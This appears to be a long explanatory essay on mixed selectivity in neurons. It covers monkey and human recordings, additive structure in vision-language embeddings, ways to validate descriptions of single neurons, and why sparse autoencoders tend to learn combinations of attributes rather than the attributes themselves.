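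### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on a combination of attributes. The mixing is linear if the response is a sum of one contribution per attribute, and non-linear if the attributes' effects also interact. Only non-linear mixing lets a population make more splits than an additive code. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* uses "mixed selectivity" only for the non-linear kind, and argues that the linear kind is rare in recordings. But Bernardi and colleagues list several studies that observed linear mixing, including Chang and Tsao's work on face cells.

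Neuroscientists coined the term for an experiment in which two monkeys had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. The monkeys then either recognised the sequence or reproduced it with eye movements. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so the two tasks gave 24 conditions. The experimenters recorded 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

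They first tested whether decoding an attribute required neurons that responded more strongly, on average, to one of its values. They added noise that made each neuron's average response the same for both tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. A decoder could still identify the task from the population's activity, although less accurately, especially early in the trial. It could also identify each object after they removed the neurons' average selectivity for that object.

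The four coloured shapes show how this is possible. A neuron that fires only for the red circle and the blue square has the same average response to red as to blue. If a second neuron fires only for the two circles, the two neurons together identify each object and therefore its colour, even though neither responds more to one colour on average. But this code for colour is not reusable, because going from blue to red raises the first neuron's activity for circles and lowers it for squares, so no single linear readout of the two neurons can identify colour for both shapes.

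The experimenters also estimated how many of the 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible yes-or-no questions about the 24 conditions a linear readout could answer. As they included more neurons, the estimate rose to all of them, which corresponds to 24 dimensions. Simulated neurons that each tracked one attribute gave fewer than eight dimensions. The larger populations included artificial neurons, which the experimenters made by relabelling the objects in the real recordings.

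When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the dimensionality fell, although a decoder could still identify both objects just as well. The fall disappeared when the experimenters removed the non-linear part of each neuron's response. Interactions between attributes may therefore help the animal choose the right action, even if they add nothing to its memory of the objects. But this evidence is only a correlation, and a lapse of attention, for example, could have caused both the errors and the weaker interactions.

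Mixing may also protect information from noise. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes are more reliable whatever the task, even if the readout is not linear. We can see one reason by scaling both codes for the coloured shapes so that every object's vector has length 1. The closest two objects are then 1 apart in the compositional code and √2 (about 1.41) apart in the conjunction code, so the same amount of noise is less likely to make one object look like another in the conjunction code. This gives brains a reason to use interactions even where an additive code would generalise better.

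### Monkeys that infer a change of rules

Bernardi and colleagues designed their experiment around context, meaning which of two sets of rules applied. On each trial, two monkeys saw one of four images, none of which showed the context, and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a reward for two of the images and only avoided a penalty for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. The correct action reversed for every image, and the reward changed for two of them.

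After the rules changed, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong. Their accuracy then rose above chance for the remaining images, even the first time each one appeared under the new rules. They had evidently learned that the four rules changed together.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex and 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Combinations of context, reward and action defined eight conditions. To avoid assuming which attributes mattered, they tested all 35 ways of dividing these conditions into two groups of four. For each division, they trained a decoder on three conditions from each group and tested it on the two left out.

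The first analysis used activity from just before each new image appeared, when the neurons could reflect only the previous trial. An ordinary decoder could read most of the 35 splits, but few splits passed the held-out test. Context and reward passed in all three areas. Action passed in the two frontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although an ordinary decoder could read it there too.

Two results for context show that ordinary decoding can be accurate even when the held-out score is at chance. Before the image appeared, ordinary decoding of context from the anterior cingulate cortex had an accuracy of about 0.9, and the held-out score was about 0.8. After the image appeared, ordinary decoding from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also had an accuracy of about 0.9, but the held-out score was at chance. The dorsolateral prefrontal neurons carried information about context in a form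 that differed between conditions, much as the conjunction code does for colour.

The codes that passed the held-out test were not purely additive either. The average accuracy over the 35 splits was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas before the image, and 0.88 or 0.89 afterwards. All 100 noisy boxes that Bernardi and colleagues simulated for each area had a lower average than the real neurons. The brain's code therefore combines reusable directions with interactions that allow other splits, as the compositional code with a fifth neuron does.

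They also tested an artificial network for which the right answer was known. It was trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. In the last hidden layer, an ordinary decoder could read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four almost perfectly. But when tested on digits left out of its training, the decoder performed significantly above chance only for the two splits the network had learned to report. This is good evidence that the test can distinguish the attributes that training made reusable from the many others that a decoder can read.

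The link to behaviour is less secure. When the monkeys made errors, the held-out score for context fell significantly in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 respectively, and none of these falls was significant. But in the two frontal areas these falls were almost as large as those in the held-out score, and their estimates were about three times as uncertain. The data therefore do not show that errors involve a loss of reusable structure in particular, rather than a general loss of information about the context.

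The monkeys had practised all eight conditions, so the held-out ones were new only to the decoder. Bernardi and colleagues assume that a decoder's success on such conditions predicts how the animal would handle a situation it has never encountered, and they note that testing this will require new experiments.

### Reuse that appears with learning

If reusable codes help animals generalise, they should develop as the animals learn. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that early in learning, neurons' preferences for shape in one set of stimuli had little relation to their preferences in another (r = 0.15, not significant). By the end, the correlation was 0.48. A shape decoder trained on one set also became more accurate on the other. The accuracy of ordinary shape decoding did not change, so the neurons already carried the information, and learning made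 its form more consistent across the two sets.

The study found that XOR also carried over between sets of stimuli, and did so from the start. A combination of attributes can therefore itself be reusable. XOR is an interaction between two attributes, but it behaves like an ordinary shared attribute across sets of stimuli.

In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), Courellis, Minxha and colleagues looked for the same geometry in neurosurgical patients. They recorded neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex during a task that required inference. Only the hippocampus represented several of the task's attributes in an abstract form, and only after the patients had learned to make the inferences. These attributes included one that the patients had to discover. The geometry was similar whether patients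 learned by trial and error or from spoken instructions, so it does not require the long practice the monkeys had. The timing fits the idea that abstract codes support inference, but the codes could also result from learning to infer.

### Parts of tasks in shared subspaces

A brain could also reuse an attribute across tasks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained two monkeys to classify stimuli by colour or by shape and to answer with an eye movement. The three tasks shared parts:

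| Task | Attribute to classify | Direction of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

If the brain reuses these parts, a colour classifier trained on C2 should work on C1, and a classifier for eye movements trained on S1 should also work on C1. Both predictions held for 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex. The colour classifier exceeded chance from 65 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, and the movement classifier from 128 milliseconds. The planned movement alone could not explain the colour classifier's success, because the same colour called for different movements in the two tasks.

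The shared subspaces also seemed to work in sequence. In C1, the strength of the colour signal on a given trial predicted the later strength of the movement signal along the diagonal that C1 uses, but not along the one that C2 uses. This correlation adds evidence that the brain passes information from one shared subspace to the other, which a classifier's success alone would not show. The evidence is still only correlational, because Tafazoli and colleagues did not alter the colour signal to see whether the movement changed.

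The code for movements carried over between tasks in all five areas that the team recorded. The code for colour carried over more weakly and later in the frontal eye fields, parietal cortex and inferior temporal cortex. It did not carry over significantly in the striatum, although a decoder trained within one task could read colour there. Some of these differences between areas could reflect sample size, since the team had only 64 neurons from the parietal cortex and 149 from the striatum.

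The monkeys had to work out from their rewards which task they were doing. As they discovered that C1 had replaced S1, the accuracy of the shared colour classifier rose from 64 to 69 per cent (p = 0.048; chance is 50 per cent). When they returned to C1 without a block of S1 in between, the classifier's accuracy stayed at 62 to 63 per cent while the monkeys' performance improved. The strength of the shared colour code in this area therefore explains only part of their learning.

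### Additive structure in vision-language models

The additive model can be applied to models such as CLIP, which compare pictures with captions. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) approximated CLIP's vectors for combinations of concepts as sums of one vector per concept. They call these concept vectors "ideal words" because they function like words but exist only in the model's embedding space. An attribute's vector is the average over everything that can have the attribute, as u(red) is in the additive model. They used ideal words to classify and retrieve pictures and to reduce bias.

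To see what additivity implies, suppose the model gives each caption a probability proportional to exp(x · r), where x is the picture's vector and r is the caption's. If r is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, the exponential turns the sum into a product:

P(colour, shape | picture) ∝ exp(x · u(colour)) × exp(x · v(shape))

For any given picture, colour and shape are then independent. For the four coloured shapes, the interaction term measures how far the model departs from this:

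log [P(red circle) P(blue square) / (P(red square) P(blue circle))] = x · (interaction term)

*Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions (2024)* describes how the structure of a model's vectors corresponds to conditional independence in the probabilities the model assigns.

Given a clear picture of one object, it is reasonable to treat the object's attributes as independent. If the picture shows a red circle, the color and shape are both certain, so knowing one adds nothing to what the picture reveals about the other. Captions for such pictures therefore do little to make a model represent interactions between attributes.

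A picture of a red circle beside a blue square raises the binding problem again. If caption vectors are additive, the scores for "red circle" and "blue square" add up to the same total as the scores for "red square" and "blue circle", whatever the picture's vector is. The two correct captions therefore cannot both outscore the two wrong ones. The tests by Uselis and colleagues showed that real models are only partly additive.

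### What the measures miss about single neurons

A population can pass every test for reuse even if each of its neurons mixes attributes. One example is the rotated pair "red plus circle" and "red minus circle", where the second neuron adds 1 to avoid negative activations.

| Object | Red + circle | Red − circle + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 2 | 1 |
| Red square | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 |
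| Blue square | 0 | 1 |

Neither neuron tracks colour or shape alone, but subtracting the blue response from the red response gives (1, 1) for both shapes. The cosine between the two differences is therefore 1, the interaction term is 0, and a colour probe trained on circles classifies the squares correctly. Rotating a code preserves its distances and angles, which is why Olah treats rotation as a trivial way for a representation to be distributed.

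The reverse is also possible. The conjunction code has a rotated version in which individual neurons track colour and shape perfectly:

| Object | Constant neuron | Colour neuron | Shape neuron | XOR neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red square | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Blue circle | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Blue square | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A colour probe trained on circles gives equal weight to the colour neuron and the XOR neuron, because both distinguish red circles from blue ones. For squares their contributions cancel, so the probe performs at chance and the population fails the held-out test, even though one of its neurons encodes colour perfectly. In most other rotations of the conjunction code, every neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of the four objects, and the population measures give the same results as for a code with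 one neuron per object. In the 24-condition prefrontal cortex experiment, the researchers had to check how many conditions activated each neuron to rule out that each neuron responded to only one condition.

Recordings suggest that brains use both neurons that track a single attribute and neurons that mix several. Bernardi and colleagues rarely found the first kind, and the abstract codes did not depend mainly on them. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, by Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), describes a more divided population. Sixteen patients compared pairs of pictures while answering questions such as "Bigger?". Of 3,109 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, 597 responded to the content of the pictures and 200 to the context set by the question, and the two groups were largely separate. Either arrangement could produce a high held-out score.

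Attributes in mild superposition can also pass. Suppose that a code is exactly additive but its colour and shape directions are not perpendicular. Let c be the difference between red and blue, and s the difference between circle and square. A probe trained on circles sets its threshold halfway between the red and the blue circle. Going from circles to squares then shifts its output by −c · s. The probe still classifies both squares correctly, in the absence of noise, if

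|c · s| < |c|²/2

If c and s have the same length, this requires only that the cosine between them be between −0.5 and 0.5. With a cosine of 0.1, one of the squares falls 20 per cent closer to the threshold and the other 20 per cent further away. The condition is stricter if the other attribute affects the population more strongly. If s is five times as long as c, for example, the cosine must be between −0.1 and 0.1.

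In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03, so interference from any one attribute of similar strength would barely affect the test. Shifts from several attributes can add up, but they partly cancel if their signs are random. About 250 attributes of equal strength would have to differ between the training and test inputs before the typical shift reached half of |c|². A held-out test that changes only one or two attributes is therefore unlikely to detect that the layer represents more attributes than it has dimensions.

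## How can one neuron be tested for a real shared attribute?

If a researcher thinks of a shared attribute only after seeing which inputs activate a neuron, the match may be a coincidence. Suppose a neuron fires for a random four of the sixteen coloured shapes. The chance that those four all share a colour or all share a shape is 0.4 per cent. But if the researcher can choose from 200 properties that each fit a different one of the 1,820 possible sets of four, the chance of a match rises to 200/1,820, or 11 per cent. In a layer of 512 such neurons, about 56 would match one of the properties by chance.

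The inputs that suggested an attribute can't also confirm it. Confirmation requires evidence that could have contradicted the description. The four main sources of such evidence are new categories, edited inputs, weaker activations and the network's later layers.

### New categories

The researcher describes the neuron using some categories, then uses that description, unchanged, to predict its response to other categories. Suppose a neuron fires for the red circle, square, triangle and star. The researcher describes it as responding to red, and tests it on sixteen new objects, made from four new shapes in the same colours. The prediction is that it will fire for the four red objects and no others. A neuron that fires for four of the new objects at random has a 1 in 1,820 chance of matching this prediction. The number of properties the researcher tried on the first sixteen objects no longer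 matters, because only one prediction is being tested.

A neuron for "red or striped" would also pass if all the new shapes were plain. So the researcher also has to search widely for inputs that activate the neuron and check whether they fit the description.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, fire for text that fits their descriptions, and whether the descriptions cover the text that activates them. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write each description from texts that activated the neuron. Huang and colleagues took 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and prompted another model to list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each in a sentence. On average, the neurons fired for 64 per cent of these.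 The descriptions covered only 50 per cent of the texts that activated the neurons. One neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week" fired for Wednesday but not for Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

A vague description makes this test too easy to pass. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions in that collection contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron described as tracking "mentions of pizza and related food items" fires for "mozzarella", the description seems correct, and if it doesn't fire, mozzarella may not be related closely enough to pizza. A failed prediction is also ambiguous because the neuron may track an attribute that the researcher has labelled badly, as in the example of entropy and temperature.

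### Edited inputs

New categories differ from the old ones in many ways at once, but an edit can change the attribute and keep the category, or change the category and keep the attribute. Each of the four red objects has three possible changes of shape and three of colour, so there are twelve edits of each kind. The red neuron keeps firing after all twelve shape changes and stops after all twelve colour changes. A neuron that fires for four randomly chosen objects keeps firing after about 20 per cent of either kind of edit, because the edited object has a 3 in 15 chance of being one of the other three that it fires for.

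In real inputs, it is harder to change one attribute without changing others. A zebra without stripes looks like a horse, so removing the stripes also changes the apparent category. Replacing a word can change a sentence's length, grammar and topic, and the neuron may respond to any of these.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) tests neurons for concepts in computer code by comparing their activations on two large sets of prompts. To find neurons that respond to Python loops, for example, one set would use the word "for" to begin a loop, and the other would use it in a comment, a string or part of a name. Variable names, nesting and length vary in both sets at rates measured in real code. A neuron's score is the difference between its average activations on the two sets, divided by the usual spread of its activations on ordinary code. A neuron that responds only to the word "for"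 should score about zero.

Wilam draws the prompts twice to measure how much the scores depend on the surrounding code. Shuffling the labels of the two sets shows how large the scores can be by chance, and the real scores, taken together over all neurons, must exceed 95 per cent of the shuffled ones. For compound statements, which include loops, the two sets had different mixes of neighbouring constructs, so those scores may partly reflect the neighbours.

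### Weaker activations

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can all be of one kind even if the neuron responds to several, as in the BERT illusion. To check for this, a researcher can divide the neuron's activation range into intervals and sample inputs from each. If the neuron tracks a shared attribute, inputs in higher intervals should have more of it or, if the attribute is all-or-nothing, a larger share of them should have it. But if it responds to an arbitrary mix of inputs, one kind may fill the top interval and unrelated kinds the lower ones.

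*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) makes this comparison by scoring descriptions separately within each interval. Neurons in many recent language models can also output negative numbers, so *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses a language model to write separate descriptions for a neuron's positive and negative activations.

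A neuron can be a good detector of an attribute even if many of its weak activations come from inputs without it. Suppose one input in 1,000 has the attribute and produces an activation of 10, while 1 per cent of the other inputs produce 0.5 because of interference from other features. Only about 9 per cent of the inputs that activate the neuron then have the attribute, but they account for two thirds of its total activation. The other 91 per cent matter more if later layers respond to such weak signals.

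### Effects on later layers

A neuron sends the same kind of signal to the next layer whatever activated it, because its effect is its activation multiplied by a fixed set of outgoing weights. This signal is useful for all the neuron's inputs if the neuron tracks an attribute they share, but if it mixes unrelated inputs, the next layer needs other neurons to tell them apart.

Suppose neuron A fires for red circles and blue squares, and neuron B fires for red circles and green stars. A later neuron that adds their activations and needs a total above 1.5 fires only for red circles. Switching A off removes evidence of a red circle when the input is a red circle, and of a blue square when the input is a blue square. By contrast, switching off a neuron that tracks redness removes evidence of redness for every object it responds to.

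A researcher can measure such effects in a real network by changing the neuron's activation for each kind of input and comparing the changes in the output. Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-2 XL. They gave it prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced one neuron's activation with its value for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron alone represented the year, the model should answer 2001.

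They found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's answer in this way. They then transplanted groups of neurons. On most tasks, groups chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had no more effect than random groups; the exception was descriptions of numbers. Groups chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons ranked this way accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

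A neuron can track an attribute even if changing it alone has no visible effect, because many other neurons carry the same information. The effect can also vary between inputs even when the neuron does track one attribute, since later layers are non-linear and the same signal may push one input over a threshold but not another. This variation is best compared with the variation among unrelated inputs that receive a signal of the same size.

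### Logical descriptions of image neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for descriptions automatically. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. Their images came with labels for 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts, colours and scenes, and most labels marked the exact pixels where a concept appears. They counted a neuron as active on the 0.5 per cent of pixels where its activation was highest, and measured how well a concept matched those pixels with an overlap score:

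overlap = pixels with both the concept and activation / pixels with either

An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. The search began with single concepts and kept the ten best. It then joined another concept to each with "and", "or" or "not", again kept the ten best, and repeated this until the descriptions had up to ten concepts. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. With ten concepts, the description covered sports fields and courts in general but excluded football fields, and the overlap rose to 0.17.

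Across all the neurons, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. This rise is not in itself evidence of shared attributes, because allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score when the short ones are still available. An eight-term formula can describe any four of the coloured shapes exactly, however arbitrary the choice, by listing them as "red and circle, or blue and square, or ...".

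The share of descriptions that applied to only one neuron also rose, from 42 per cent with one concept to 100 per cent with ten. Mu and Andreas interpret this as specialisation, but formulas that fit the quirks of a particular set of images would also tend to be unique. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) splits the overlap score into more basic quantities to analyse the match in more detail. Finding the best formula removes errors from an incomplete search, but a neuron that responds to an arbitrary mixture of inputs also has a best formula.

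Mu and Andreas therefore inspected the ten-concept descriptions of 128 neurons and judged which of them made sense.

| Judgement | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared attribute, related words | 50 | Towers, or bathrooms |
| Shared attribute, unrelated words | 28 | Cradle, bus or fire escape |
| Narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | Water or river, but not blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | |

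The first three groups make up 69 per cent of the sample and the last 31 per cent. These figures depend on two people's judgement of formulas they had already seen, and coincidences are most likely to mislead in that situation. Some of the 88 attributes may be coincidences, and some of the 40 mixtures may share an attribute the researchers missed.

Mu and Andreas found a neuron that responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes, and concluded that it detects vertical rails, which their data didn't label. This conclusion is plausible and can be tested. If it is right, the neuron should also respond to radiators and prison bars, and its response to a picture of a cradle should weaken when the bars are edited out or the picture is turned on its side.

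They did test some effects on the network's answers. One neuron that contributed to the answer "clean room" also detected ice and igloos, so they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor. The answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The later layer evidently failed to separate the two kinds of evidence. But this could happen whether the neuron detects an arbitrary mixture or an unlabelled attribute, such as smooth white surfaces. The change did not occur in the other networks they tried. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, criticises the approach for lacking any validation of how well grounded it is.

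### Scores for machine-written descriptions

Most recent methods use a language model to write the description, so it is not limited to a fixed list of labels. A common way to score the description is to have another model use it to predict the neuron's activation for each text, then measure the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways to score a description of a neuron. It illustrates the scoring problem using six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires for pets.

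| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit | Share of fitting pictures that activate | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure can't distinguish "pet" from the broader "animal", and the second can't distinguish it from the narrower "dog". The overlap score identifies "pet" correctly, but "dog or cat" would also get a perfect score because it fits the same three pictures. Telling the shared attribute from the union requires a new pet, such as a hamster.

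To test each measure more generally, Oikarinen and colleagues altered the positive labels of correct descriptions, either removing half at random or doubling their number by adding wrong ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap score, the related F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation was also best at identifying the right description for neurons whose function was known.

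But correlation failed when the neuron's strongest examples made up half of the sample, as they did when Bills and colleagues scored their descriptions. To explain why, Huang and colleagues use the example of a neuron that fires only for "2000" but is described as firing for "2000 and 2001". The score uses five of the strongest examples and five random ones. If one text in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it and so reveals the error is about 0.05 per cent. Among the 300 high-scoring descriptions, the original score was almost unrelated to accuracy in the new tests (a correlation of −0.1).

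Newer methods allow several descriptions per neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 texts from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning and has a language model describe each cluster. To test a description, another model writes texts that fit it. The main score is the probability that one of these texts activates the neuron more than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance level.

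| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Taken at random from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best of a neuron's five descriptions scores 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method with one description per neuron. Part of that gain comes from having five chances to find a description that fits, since the best of five random descriptions scores 0.65. The average for the neuron's own descriptions is also 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's score. These descriptions beat random ones on both the best-of-five and average scores, so they contain real information about the neuron. For a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, the best of five scored 0.71 and the average 0.52, compared with 0.55 for a method with one description per neuron.

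In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, this kind of score also did not reliably fall when a description became too narrow. Texts about dogs all activate the pet neuron, so "dog" scores as well as "pet". A method can then split the neuron into "dog" and "cat" without lowering the score, which makes the neuron seem to have two meanings instead of one shared attribute.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* rates a neuron as more polysemantic the more its five descriptions differ in meaning. If a neuron responds to vertical rails, its descriptions could mention cradles, buses and fire escapes, and it would count as highly polysemantic even though it tracks one attribute.

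*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary from neuron to neuron. The system breaks a rough description into simple conditions, groups similar ones and rewrites each group's description up to five times to improve its correlation with the neuron's activations. It found an average of about five descriptions per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in two smaller models. Rewriting raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, and the final averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the model and layer.

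A neuron can have several descriptions without having several unrelated meanings. An earlier method had described a neuron in Llama as firing for American cities such as Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla and Pullman, often near a mention of a university. Liu and colleagues obtained three descriptions of the same neuron: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any town in the world. Each is a special case of the next. "University town" may cover all the cities. If so, the neuron should respond to Ames, in Iowa, but not to a seaside resort of the same size.

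A high score for a single description doesn't prove that a neuron tracks one shared attribute either. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into more specific subunits. In a small Gemma model, it split one neuron into 24 subunits, even though a single description of that neuron had scored 0.93. The neuron responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. However, finding specific subunits isn't evidence that a neuron mixes attributes arbitrarily, because a neuron that tracked red perfectly could also be split into subunits for red circles, red squares and so on.

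### Does every set of inputs have something in common?

Any set of inputs shares some property, even if it is only membership in the set. One could therefore object to all of these tests that perhaps no neuron mixes its inputs arbitrarily. But some properties are much more informative than others.

One answer is to compare the length of a description with the length of a list. Specifying one of the 1,820 possible sets of four takes log₂ 1,820, or 10.8 bits. Naming one of eight colours and shapes takes 3 bits, so "red" saves 7.8 bits. Naming one of 200 properties takes 7.6 bits and saves only 3.2. These savings correspond to the same odds as before, since 2^−7.8 is 0.4 per cent and 2^−3.2 is 11 per cent. The members of any set also share the property of belonging to it, but if every set has its own name, giving that name takes as many bits as giving the list and saves nothing.

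The saving in description length depends on the vocabulary. "Vertical rails" is short in English but had no label among the 1,105 that Mu and Andreas used. Naming one of those labels takes about 10 bits, so a formula with ten of them takes more than 100 bits, and whether the extra length is justified depends on how much better the formula fits. The network may also have short codes for attributes that take many words to describe in English, and researchers don't know its vocabulary in advance.

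Another test is whether a description of the neuron predicts its response to new inputs. Unlike "belongs to this list", "red" gives a prediction for inputs that aren't on the list. A description can succeed only partly, though. Those that Huang and colleagues tested were right far more often than random ones but still missed half of the activating texts. Prediction also doesn't separate one attribute from a union of two, since a neuron for "red or square" fires for red hexagons and purple squares, as its description predicts.

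Checking how the network uses the neuron's output can help with such unions, because it shows whether the network treats the two kinds of input alike. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron fired when the second sentence contained "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping", and its outgoing weights favoured "contradiction". The three words contribute different meanings to a sentence, but they often occurred in contradictions in the training data. For this network, their shared attribute is that they are evidence for a contradiction.

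Whether this counts as a real attribute is partly a matter of definition. The criterion is also easy to meet in a network's last hidden layer, because each neuron there adds the same set of contributions to the possible answers whichever input activated it. A stricter measure is how often other neurons must cancel those contributions to produce the right answer. If they must do so for half of the inputs that activate the neuron, it is closer to an arbitrary mixture than if they must do so for one in twenty.

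## Do sparse autoencoders recover attributes or their combinations?

Testing neurons one at a time will miss any attribute whose direction is spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a larger network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, its dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has its own direction and activation.

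Given an activation vector x, the encoder computes the latents' activations f, and the decoder uses them to produce an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Here E is a matrix of weights, dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and b and c are constants. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the error, and the second penalizes summed activation, which keeps most latents at zero for any one input. The directions usually have length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each input (TopK), or the strongest across a batch of inputs (BatchTopK).

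The training objective of a sparse autoencoder rewards descriptions with few active latents. A description that reuses attributes often needs more active latents than one that uses their combinations, so the latents may not match the features the network itself uses, although researchers hoped they would.

### Why combinations cost less

Suppose a network represents a red square as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for red and one for square. A dictionary with a latent for each attribute reconstructs this sum exactly with two activations of 1, so the sparsity penalty (λ times the sum of the activations) is 2λ. A dictionary with a "red square" latent, whose direction is (red + square)/√2, also reconstructs it exactly, but with one activation of √2. The penalty is then about 1.41λ, which is 29 per cent lower. If the design instead limits the number of active latents, the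 combination still has an advantage because it uses one latent rather than two.

Eight attribute latents are enough to represent all sixteen coloured shapes, but a dictionary with room for sixteen latents gets a lower penalty by learning the combinations. With room for only eight, it does better by learning the attributes, because eight combination latents would cover only half the objects. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with three colours and three shapes, where a small dictionary may learn the six attributes and a larger one the nine combinations. A larger dictionary can therefore be a worse guide to the network.

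Combining attributes in one latent reduces the sparsity penalty more as the number of attributes grows, since m perpendicular attributes add m to the penalty with separate latents and √m with a single combined one. But the number of combinations grows much faster. Ten attributes with four values each need 40 latents, while their combinations would need more than a million. A real dictionary can't hold all of these, and the common combinations are the most likely to get a latent because they reduce the total penalty the most.

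A clean "red square" latent is therefore poor evidence that the network stores red squares separately. If the network used a conjunction code, with a perpendicular direction for each object, the dictionary would still contain sixteen latents that fire for the same objects. The two codes can't be told apart by looking only at which inputs activate each latent, because only the latents' directions differ. The cosine between the latents for "red square" and "red circle" is 0.5 when the network adds attributes, since both contain red, and 0 in the conjunction code.

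### A toy network with known attributes

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this in about the smallest case possible. They used four attributes in two sets, like two colours and two shapes, and each input normally contained one from each set. A small network, of the kind Elhage and colleagues studied, compressed the attributes into two dimensions. It stored the two colours as opposite directions and the two shapes as another opposite pair. Anders and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and compared the latents' directions with those of the attributes.

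| Strengths of the colour and the shape | What the autoencoders learned |
|---|---|
| Always equal | Mostly combinations; one of the five runs shown found a single attribute |
| Independent, each between 0 and 1 | Combinations almost every time |
| Independent, but three quarters of inputs had only a colour or only a shape | Attributes more often, but not reliably |

An extra penalty on latents with similar directions did not help.

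The result in the top row is weak evidence about autoencoders. If colour and shape always have equal strength, every activation lies on one of the diagonals between the colour axis and the shape axis, so the combinations are the natural description of the data. Anders accepted this criticism in the discussion below the post.

The middle row is more informative, and a short calculation suggests why it had this result. Let the colour have strength a and the shape strength b. With attribute latents, the penalty on summed activations is a + b, which averages 1. Combination latents can rebuild the same point from the combination it contains and a neighbouring one that shares the stronger attribute. Their penalty is √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94. The average penalty is thus about 6 per cent lower for combinations, even when the strengths vary independently. If the activations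 were squared before summing, the two descriptions would have the same penalty, as they did for ReLU neurons in positive and negative pairs, so the preference for combinations comes from summing the unsquared activations.

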